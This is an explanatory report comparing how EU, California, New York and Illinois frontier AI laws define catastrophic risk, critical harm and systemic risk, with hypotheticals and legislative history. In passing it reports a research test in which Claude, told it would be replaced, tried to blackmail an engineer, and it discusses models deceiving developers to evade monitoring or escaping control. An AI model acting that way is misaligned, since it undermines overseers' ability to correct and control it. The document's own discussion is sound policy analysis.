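# Catastrophic risk, critical harm and systemic risk: how frontier AI laws define the dangers developers must assess

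## The laws and what a risk definition does in them

Frontier AI laws put duties on the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, translate and answer questions about chemistry without separate training for each task. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one. The EU's AI Act regulates many uses of AI, and one part of it deals with "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, and Illinois's is the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315.

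Each of these laws defines one kind of danger and attaches duties to it, rather than making developers look for every harm a model might do. The three states call the danger "catastrophic risk", which is roughly a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident of a listed kind. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and also covers risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

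New York no longer uses the term "critical harm", though it still circulates. The bill that the state's legislature passed in June 2025 used it, and commentary from that time, such as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, describes it. The amendment of March 2026, printed in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article before it took effect and adopted California's definition instead. Serious injuries count toward the casualty threshold just as deaths do, and the number must exceed 50, so an incident that kills nobody and seriously injures 51 people meets it. Some coverage, such as Kiowa County Press' *California, New York could become first states to enact laws*, loosely describes the threshold as the deaths of 50 or more people.

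### Dates and status

| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 for new models; 2 August 2027 for models released earlier | In force; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Original: 19 December 2025. Amendment: 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
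| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Signed, not yet in force |

California was the first state to enact a frontier AI law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, a year later (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the original RAISE Act on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the result as a "Sacramento Effect", in which other states follow California. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* gives the exact date of the second signature.

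Illinois followed with its own law in July, according to the Crowell & Moring alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* reports that the rules on ownership disclosures and whistleblowers start in 2027, and those on risk frameworks and audits in 2028.

In the EU, new models had to comply from August 2025, but for the first year the European Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

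The state laws may not last in their present form. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in Congress circulated a draft bill that would freeze state laws on how developers build models for three years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the draft's own definition of catastrophic risk uses the same figures as the state laws, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. Most of the states' definition could therefore survive in federal law even if Congress overrides the state laws themselves.

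California is considering additions to its law. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft proposals on mandatory independent checks, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published its recommendations on 18 November (Varona 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Who has to comply

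All four laws sort models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them. A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts those numbers repeatedly. Each addition or multiplication in that process is one operation. The states set their threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations a second, would perform that many in about 29 days. The EU's threshold is 10^25, which the same cluster would reach in about three days.

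The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards the computing total. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer", and most of the demanding duties apply only to that group. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. New York added the revenue test by amendment; Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original act defined large developers by computing alone.

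The EU has no revenue test. Its law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities falls in the systemic-risk class. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The state laws allow no rebuttal, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if its developer believes it is harmless.

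Few models had crossed the states' threshold when California passed its law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that October that "only a few" had, including recent models from OpenAI and xAI. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the number as a handful, but cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

The threshold may not capture the right models, because computing power is a rough measure of danger and more efficient training could put a risky model below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Its models at that time fell below 10^26 operations, but US government testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American models.

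California's legislature saw this problem coming. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. "Catastrophic risk" is missing from that list. California has thus scheduled regular maintenance for the question of who has to comply and none for the question of what they must look for. (New York and Illinois leave more room: from 2028 and 2029 their agencies report each year on any changes to the law that they think it needs.)

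### What depends on the definition

In SB 53 the words "catastrophic risk" run through nearly every duty:

- A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the statute defines as protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The developer sets its own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose one.
- On releasing a new model, every frontier developer publishes a transparency report. Some of its contents have nothing to do with risk (release date, languages, intended uses, a way to get in touch). A large developer has to add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.
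- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models.
- Every frontier developer reports critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. Two of the four kinds of incident refer back to catastrophic risk.
- No frontier developer, large or small, may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Reasonable statements in good faith are exempt.

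The definition therefore determines which findings trigger the developer's duties. Suppose testers find that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent and can also write political falsehoods that voters find unusually convincing. If the nerve-agent finding is serious enough, the developer must assess it against its thresholds, apply the mitigations in its framework, summarise the assessment on release and tell the truth about it. The finding about voters triggers none of these duties, so the company may leave it out of the framework and the report, and SB 53's ban on false statements would not cover what the company said about it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the same finding could well count as "harmful manipulation", which signatories must always assess.

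The risk definition does not block a release in any of the three states. SB 53 sets no level of catastrophic risk above which a model becomes illegal. It penalizes large developers up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or report, making false statements or breaking their own frameworks. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers.

The law's purpose helps explain this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Legislatures may lock in bad policy if they act early, but may act too late if they wait. The law therefore starts by making companies produce evidence about risks to inform later laws. If that is the purpose, the risk definition matters even more than the penalties suggest, because it determines which dangers the state will have evidence about. For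 a danger outside the definition, the next legislature will have no required assessments or summaries to read, and quite possibly no incident reports.

New York and Illinois keep the same structure but set stricter terms. Both cut the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours and raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which the other two don't. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further signs of it.

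In the EU, the definition helps determine which models belong to the regulated class and sets out what their providers must look for. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make them misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the systemic risks they may pose at EU level. Providers must also report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

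The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, turns these short phrases into procedures. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, a step with no counterpart in the state laws. According to the summary on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they may go ahead with development and release only if the risks are acceptable.

In the EU, whether an incident must be reported depends on the meaning of "serious incident". OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty to report may be part of the reason.

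### Four ideas behind the definitions

**Severity and probability.** Severity is how bad a harm would be, and probability is how likely it is. One fault in an AI agent might have a 1 in 10 chance each year of seriously injuring 5 people, and another a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 5,000. Each would average half a victim a year. The state definition excludes the first because 5 victims is below its threshold. The second counts only if 1 in 10,000 makes a "foreseeable and material" risk, and the statutes attach no number to those words. Signatories of the EU's Code have to estimate both severity and probability, though they may do so in words instead of figures.

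**Uplift** is the extra ability a model gives a person to do harm, over what that person could do without it. Suppose people with no laboratory training have a week to plan how to make a poison. If 5 in 100 come up with a workable plan using a search engine, and 20 in 100 do so using the model, the uplift is 15 in 100. A chatbot that recites a published textbook gives little uplift, because people could read the textbook themselves. The state definition does not use the word, but one of its exclusions rests on a similar idea. It leaves out information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than a foundation model.

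**Material contribution** concerns the link between the model and a particular harm. Suppose a group uses a frontier model and then releases a nerve agent in a railway station. The model contributed materially if it solved a step on which the group's chemists had been stuck for a year, but it hardly contributed if it only translated a supplier's invoice. The model need not be the sole or main cause. None of the three states defines "materially", so it remains unclear how much contribution is enough.

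**Risk and incident.** The laws distinguish risks, which may happen, from incidents, which already have. Suppose a developer's tests show in March that its model could help someone make a chemical weapon. That risk belongs in the developer's assessments. If someone uses the model to make such a weapon in June and 60 people are seriously injured, that is an incident, and in California the developer has 15 days from discovering it to file a report. The two ideas overlap at one point. Under the state laws, a model that deceives its own developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident even when nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

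## Catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois

California wrote the definition of catastrophic risk that New York and Illinois later adopted, so SB 53 is the place to start. The definition is one long sentence followed by three exclusions. In the enacted text, printed in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a risk counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

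1. The risk is foreseeable and material.
2. It comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity will materially contribute to the harm.
4. The harm passes one of two thresholds: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or listed crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.
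7. None of the exclusions applies.

### A risk that passes every test

Suppose a large developer is about to release a new model and has hired biologists to test it. They find that it can coach people with a year of university biology through growing a dangerous bacterium, using photographs of their cultures to work out what went wrong. The biologists conclude that a small group with this help could make 300 people seriously ill at one indoor event. This is a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but fairly small changes to these facts would take it outside the definition.

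The biologists' report makes the risk foreseeable, and a plausible route to 300 victims presumably makes it material, though the statute defines neither word. In ordinary negligence law, a harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated it, and a California court would probably start there. On that reading, the developer is responsible for dangers it should have found as well as those it did find. "Material" is less clear. It must exclude remote possibilities, but the statute gives no figure for how remote. SB 53's closing provisions, in AGORA's copy, require courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors a broad reading.

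The risk must also come from something the developer does with the model, and the four activities on the list cover nearly everything. Releasing the model to the public is deployment. So is letting outsiders modify it or build it into their own software, but handing it to a testing firm for evaluation is not. "Use" includes running a model only inside the company, and "storage" includes keeping its weights on a server from which someone might steal them. The developer in the example could cancel the release and keep the model for its own researchers, and the law would still apply to it. (Far fewer people could then misuse the model, of course, so the risk might no longer be material.)

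The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations asked legislators to make clear that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. Their letter appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September. The enacted law contains no such provision, so a developer that publishes a model's weights probably has to consider what other people could turn the model into.

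In the example, the model contributes materially because the group's cultures would keep failing without it. If the group already included a microbiologist who could quickly diagnose a failed culture, the model would contribute much less, and the risk might not count as catastrophic.

The 300 victims count toward the 50 only if they are seriously ill. The statute doesn't define "serious injury", so it's unclear whether three days in hospital would be enough. Deaths and serious injuries appear to count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would qualify. But the statute doesn't combine casualties with damage, so an incident with 40 serious injuries and $900 million in damage reaches neither figure.

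The financial threshold covers both tangible and intangible property, so destroyed data probably counts along with wrecked buildings. A fall in a company's share price does not count, because a separate section excludes lost equity value. If a cyberattack destroys company records worth $600 million and shareholders lose $5 billion on the news, only the $600 million could count toward the threshold.

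One poisoned event is clearly a single incident. But if the group made 10 people ill at each of 30 events over a year, a developer could argue that these were 30 incidents, each far below the threshold, because the statute doesn't define "incident". An earlier draft of the bill included language covering this case.

The example must also involve one of the three kinds of conduct, and it falls under the weapons clause. That clause covers expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a weapon, so it would also apply if the group had stolen the bacterium and needed help only with spreading it. The laws also leave "expert-level" undefined. The term presumably describes the quality of the help, and diagnosing a failed culture from a photograph is the sort of problem people take to an expert.

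The autonomous-conduct clause applies only where the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". It covers cyberattacks and any conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. Theft includes theft by false pretense, which means obtaining property by lying. The clause compares the model's conduct to a human's because a model cannot be guilty of a crime.

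The evasion clause covers a model escaping the control of its developer or user, but the definition also requires a risk of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses. The risk that a model might copy itself to an outside server and do no harm there would not qualify.

The most important exclusion is for information already available elsewhere. It would cover a growth recipe from a microbiology textbook, but not coaching based on photographs of this group's own cultures, since no book contains it. The other source also has to be something "other than a foundation model", so a developer can't defend its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same help.

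Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as an authorized military cyber operation, but not activity of state or foreign governments. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. This adds very little, because the definition already requires a material contribution, but it may reassure developers whose models run inside other companies' products.

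A risk must meet every condition in the definition to count as catastrophic. Suppose the same model gave a hospital chain wrong dosing advice that seriously injured 300 patients in one night. The developer might have foreseen this, and the number of casualties is the same as before. But the risk would not be catastrophic under the statute, because bad medical advice isn't a weapon, a listed crime or an escape from control.

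### The second definition, for whistleblowers

California enacted the definition twice. The duties to assess and report use the version described above. The whistleblower protections, which are in the state's Labor Code, use a nearly identical version that refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model". A foundation model is any general-purpose model trained on broad data, however much computing power was used to train it.

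The difference matters for the smaller models of large companies. Suppose a frontier developer also sells a smaller model, trained with only 10^25 operations, that gives the same coaching on bacteria. Under SB 53, the company doesn't have to include that model in its framework or publish an assessment of it. But an employee who reports the danger to the state's attorney general may still be protected from retaliation. To qualify, the employee must work on assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger to the public is specific and substantial.

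### How the definition changed in 2025

The definition originated in a much smaller version of SB 53, which in early March 2025 proposed little more than a public computing cluster and protections for whistleblowers. AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025* (2025) preserves that version, which called the danger "critical risk" and used the term only to determine what employees could safely report. The term was still in use in April, when the Senate Judiciary Committee's *CalCompute* (2025) analyzed the bill.

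By July, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, had added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and the term had become "catastrophic risk". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025) sets out the 8 July version. The table compares these two drafts with the law Newsom signed.

| | Early March 2025 | 8 July 2025 | Enacted, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
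| Link between model and harm | "Will result in" | "Will materially contribute to" | Same as July |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm above $1 billion | Damage to rights in money or property | Same as March | Damage to, or loss of, property; lost equity value doesn't count |
| Limit on the event | None | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident |
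| Weapons | Creation and release | Expert-level assistance in creation or release | Same as July |
| Cyberattacks | Any | Model conducts one or assists in one | Model acts with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Any that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, with limited human intervention | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
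| Evading control | Included | Included | Included |
| Exclusions | None | None | Three |

Successive drafts both widened and narrowed the definition. Between March and July, Wiener loosened the required link between the model and the harm, and the weapons clause came to cover creation without release. Adding "use" to the list of activities brought in models that a company runs only for itself. Most of the changes after July narrowed the definition, but lowering the casualty figure from 100 to 50 widened it.

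That figure fell from 100 to 50 between 8 July and 2 September. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a floor analysis of the 2 September text, gives the new figure, though it loosely describes the threshold as 50 deaths. Neither it nor the committee's analysis nine days later gives a reason for the change.

The July draft also covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". That wording would have covered the group that makes 10 people ill at each of 30 events, since a year-long campaign by one group is clearly a course of conduct. By 5 September only "single incident" remained. According to the list of versions in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, the Assembly amended the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, so it removed the other words in one of those three rounds.

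The change to the cyberattack clause may have mattered even more. In July, the list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack, so it would have covered a criminal gang's use of a model to write code for an attack on a power grid. The enacted clause covers an attack only if it is the model's own conduct, without meaningful human oversight, and a gang that directs the model closely may be providing that oversight.

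The list of other crimes also shrank. Under California law, "serious or violent felony" includes arson and kidnapping, but the enacted list includes neither.

Replacing "rights in money or property" with "damage to, or loss of, property" probably changed less than it seems to, because money in a bank account is intangible property and theft is on the list of crimes. The committee's September analysis uses the new phrase in its summary of the bill and the old one in its explanation, apparently because staff reused their explanation from July.

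Legislators made much of this narrowing "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee listed the new exclusions alongside much larger concessions: legislators dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislative staff had called the 2 September version of the bill "light-touch" in their floor analysis. In their revised analysis of the 5 September text, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), they called it "extremely light-touch".

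The final wording then went through quickly. The Assembly had amended the bill so heavily on the floor that it went back to the privacy committee on 11 September, six days after the last amendment. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), a transcript of the hearing, shows that the chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, limited each side to two witnesses with two minutes each. If a court has to decide whether a string of small attacks is a "single incident," it will find that legislators removed broader wording. That favors a narrow reading, which is in tension with the instruction to construe the act liberally.

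### New York and Illinois

New York copied California's definition closely. The version in the state's code, New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), opens with the same words. The March 2026 amendment, published by the New York State Senate, matches SB 53 from "foreseeable and material risk" to the start of the weapons clause, except that it spells out "fifty" and "one billion dollars". New York also addresses lost equity value in a separate section, as California does.

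The statement of purpose in New York's law also comes from California. New York's legislature declared that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", and California's findings end with the same point.

The main benefit for developers is that they can reuse their work. Morrison Foerster advises companies to check whether they can also use their existing risk-management documents for New York. If the two states had defined the danger differently, a developer would have needed two sets of tests, or one set broad enough for both.

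According to some law-firm summaries, New York's evasion clause differs in that a model that evades control counts only if it does so in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". That wording would be odd in a definition of catastrophic risk, because it would make the definition circular.

The phrase does appear in New York's law, but in the list of critical safety incidents. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a reference page for the insurance industry, reproduces that list. The phrase limits the incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. SB 53 has the same words in the same place. The summaries have most likely combined two provisions, in which case the states do not differ on this point.

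Illinois's SB 315 keeps the two figures and the single-incident requirement. Law firms report that it adds fraud to the listed crimes, though their summaries are a poor guide to the effect of one word in a statute. The addition would be modest in any case, because California already includes theft by false pretense, which covers a model that tricks a bank into sending it money. Fraud is broader, since someone can commit it without taking any property. For example, it might include a model rigging a market by spreading false reports. The fraud would still have to cost more than $1 billion in a single incident. For stock market fraud to reach that total, lost equity value would have to count, which depends on Illinois's own rule about equity.

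### The federal draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a discussion draft for comment that is the closest thing to a national definition. It uses the states' two figures, according to Broadband Breakfast. The draft has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

California prepared for a possible federal law in SB 53, which does not apply where federal law preempts it. Even without preemption, the state's Office of Emergency Services can let developers meet their duty to report incidents by following a federal rule, provided that the rule is at least as strict and is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A federal law with nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk would easily qualify. One with a higher casualty threshold might not, since developers would have to report fewer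 incidents.

### The case for a narrow definition

Supporters of SB 53 argued that a law on frontier AI should address the gravest dangers that are new to these models. The idea came from an expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, advised legislators to focus on "marginal risk", meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines.

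The committee used this idea to justify including the three kinds of conduct, writing that in each case the capability would previously have required expert knowledge. According to its analysis, a search engine might lead someone to a list of the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model could pull the scattered information together and guide that person through making one of them. A large cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, but a model might now write the malicious code and find the weak points by itself.

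The idea that models give ordinary people an expert's abilities explains why weapons and cyberattacks are on the list, but not why theft and assault are, since people have always committed those without expertise. The new risk with those crimes is that a model could commit them without anyone directing it. The committee also relied on this idea when it wrote that models could commit crimes or evade control in ways that earlier technologies could not. The definition therefore combines these two ideas of marginal risk.

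In its findings, the legislature named the dangers as "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". The expert report gave the same examples of risks with "unclear but growing evidence". In a California State Senate press release, Wiener quoted the report's judgment that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown between its March 2025 draft and its final version in June.

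Some of the evidence before legislators was weaker than this suggests. The committee described an MIT classroom exercise in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour and obtained instructions for making them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not measure marginal risk. The committee also cited a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system to seek out toxicity, and it produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. SB 53 would not apply to that specialized system, because the law covers only models "designed for generality of output".

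On loss of control, the committee mentioned a test by the AI company Anthropic. Researchers told its Claude model that a new system would replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model tried to blackmail him. The committee acknowledged that this happened in a research setting and that experts disagree considerably about the danger.

In the same analysis, the committee wrote that deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and job losses had already had real effects, while scientists were still debating the risks of mass harm by malicious users and loss of control. Supporters of the definition therefore have to argue from the severity of the harms it covers rather than the strength of the evidence for them. People can sue over discrimination or correct a false report after the fact, and legislators can learn from early cases, but the first case involving an engineered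 pathogen might already be a catastrophe.

Supporters also argued that the duties would be clear and cheap to follow. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, wrote that the requirements were minimal compared with what large companies already did voluntarily. Anthropic, the only frontier developer on the committee's list of supporters, agreed. It praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and warned that without such a law, competition could push companies to scale back their safety programs. Anthropic had an interest in the bill, since it already published the kind of documents that SB 53 would require, and the law would make its rivals do the same. That interest doesn't make the argument wrong, because companies that follow a costly safety practice do have reason to want it to be compulsory for everyone.

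SB 53 is clear about which subjects a developer must study, so a developer can leave election disinformation or job losses out of its framework. The law is much less clear about how serious a finding has to be, because it doesn't define "foreseeable", "material", "expert-level" or "meaningful".

Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, told legislators that the definition was vague and would leave too much to the judgment of regulators and whistleblowers. Its letter was partly out of date by then. It objected to a $100 million threshold for training costs that the bill no longer contained, and it quoted the test as "materially likely", words that are absent from the July and September definitions. But the enacted wording is also vague. SB 53 deals with this mostly by letting each large developer set its own thresholds and then holding it to them. This gives the developer certainty,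 but it leaves the public with a different standard for each company.

The findings state that the law should track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The computing and revenue thresholds provide nearly all of this protection. A startup with a small model would be exempt however broadly California defined catastrophic risk. The narrow definition mainly saves effort for large developers, which have fewer dangers to test for and write up.

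The legislature acknowledged that models from the smaller companies it exempted "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law. Newsom had similarly warned, when he vetoed SB 1047, that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as large ones or more so. Trade associations made the argument again in September 2025, quoting the expert report's advice against thresholds based on developer size, but SB 53 kept its revenue threshold.

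## Critical harm, the definition New York passed and then replaced

The term "critical harm" comes from SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in September 2024. According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, it meant mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, that a model caused or materially enabled in one of three ways:

- creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
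- conducting a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or instructing someone in one
- acting without supervision in a way that would be criminal if a human did it

The bill also covered other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity. This clause would presumably have covered an attack in which terrorists used a model to design an ordinary bomb that brought down a stadium, even if they used none of the listed weapons, attacked no computers and made every decision themselves. Neither New York's later definition nor SB 53's would cover that attack. But a developer would find it very hard to write a test for harms that the law describes only as comparable to other harms.

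An earlier draft of SB 1047 called the danger a "hazardous capability". According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the draft counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". This is effectively an uplift test.

Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the inspiration for the RAISE Act. The New York sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, kept the term "critical harm" and the phrase "caused or materially enabled". Their main test for a frontier model, more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, also appears in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047. But in defining critical harm, the sponsors replaced "mass casualties" with a specific number, doubled the dollar threshold for damage and left out the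 clause for other grave harms.

### The definition in the original RAISE Act

The bill that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), set two alternative thresholds for critical harm: 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or damages to rights in money or property of $1 billion or more. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to cause or materially enable the harm, either through a weapon or through a crime that a model committed autonomously. The table compares this definition with California's.

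| | Original RAISE Act: critical harm | SB 53: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | At least $1 billion in damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property; lost equity value doesn't count |
| Limit on the event | None | Single incident |
| Developer's activity | Use, storage or release | Development, storage, use or deployment |
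| Weapons | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance in creation or release |
| Autonomous conduct | Any penal-law crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or soliciting or aiding one | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft |
| Evading control | No separate route | Separate route |
| Harm by another person | Three-part test | No special rule |
| Exclusions | None | Three |

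Much of New York's wording matches the March 2025 draft of SB 53, which also referred to "rights in money or property" and to crimes requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. California kept revising its definition while New York's bill awaited the governor's decision, so the two definitions differed more by September than in the spring.

New York's casualty threshold was higher than California's, but its definition was otherwise broader. It had no single-incident limit, so it would have covered the group that poisons 10 people at each of 30 events. It also covered many more crimes. Suppose an unsupervised model running a chemical plant vents toxic gas to keep to its production schedule and seriously injures 150 neighbors. Under New York's definition, any crime of recklessness could have been enough, whereas under California's the conduct would have to amount to murder, assault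 or another listed crime.

SB 53's definition covers more cases in which a model escapes control. If an escaped model accidentally crashed a hospital's computers, leaving 200 patients seriously injured, that would fit SB 53's evasion clause. Under the original RAISE Act, it would be critical harm only if the model's conduct amounted to a crime. That act addressed escape in its testing rules instead, which required developers to describe how they would test whether a model could evade control in a way that increased the risk of critical harm.

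### When another person does the harm

A model rarely releases a nerve agent by itself, so the weapons route would nearly always have involved a human attacker. For those cases the original act had a special rule. A harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicted counted as the developer's only if three things were true:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm.
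2. The attacker's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated the harm.

Suppose a group uses a frontier model to solve the hardest step in making a nerve agent, then kills 120 people with the agent. The model's help is probably a substantial factor in the deaths. The second condition is much harder to meet. The developer of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that somebody will try to misuse it, but could argue that no particular massacre is a *probable* consequence of releasing the chatbot.

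The third condition could have had the perverse effect of giving the best defense to the developer of the least controllable model. If nobody knew how to stop a model from helping poisoners, perhaps no reasonable precaution could have prevented the harm. A court could have avoided this result by treating a decision to withhold the model as a safety protocol, but the act left unclear whether it was one.

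The bill's earlier "A" print, which the New York State Senate also publishes, required only that the developer's activities make it "substantially easier or more likely" for the attacker to inflict the harm. That is close to the uplift test in the early draft of SB 1047. Before the final vote, legislators reprinted the bill and replaced this test with the three conditions, which resemble the way courts assign responsibility for accidents. The reprint also changed "limited human intervention" to "no meaningful human intervention" and removed annual audits and whistleblower protections. These changes narrowed the bill considerably before the governor asked for any changes.

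SB 53 has no such rule and has less need of one, because California's definition mostly determines which risks a developer must study and describe. A company can describe a risk without being to blame for it. New York attached a heavier duty to its definition, so it mattered much more whose fault the harm would be.

### A ban on unreasonable risk

The original RAISE Act made it illegal for a large developer to deploy a frontier model when the deployment posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and a separate clause required appropriate safeguards against the same risk. The definition therefore set a standard of conduct, and a developer that published an honest and complete account of its tests could still break the law by releasing the model.

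"Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company that canceled a public launch but used the model to write its software would still have been deploying it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act limit the word to making a model available to third parties.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and could also ask a court for an injunction. The injunction was probably the stronger power against a dangerous model, because a court could have ordered the developer to stop deploying it. Under the amended text from the New York State Senate, the attorney general can sue only for civil penalties, with much lower limits.

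The amended act keeps one bar on deployment, which does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A large developer may not deploy a frontier model in New York without filing an ownership disclosure and paying its share of the regulator's costs.

A developer can also violate the amended act by releasing a model in breach of a promise in its own framework, but the developer chooses what to promise. Under the original act, a court would have decided what was unreasonable.

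### Seventy people injured

Suppose a frontier model provides the guidance an expert chemist would, and a small group uses it to make a nerve agent and release it in a theater. Nobody dies, but 70 people suffer serious injuries, and there is little property damage.

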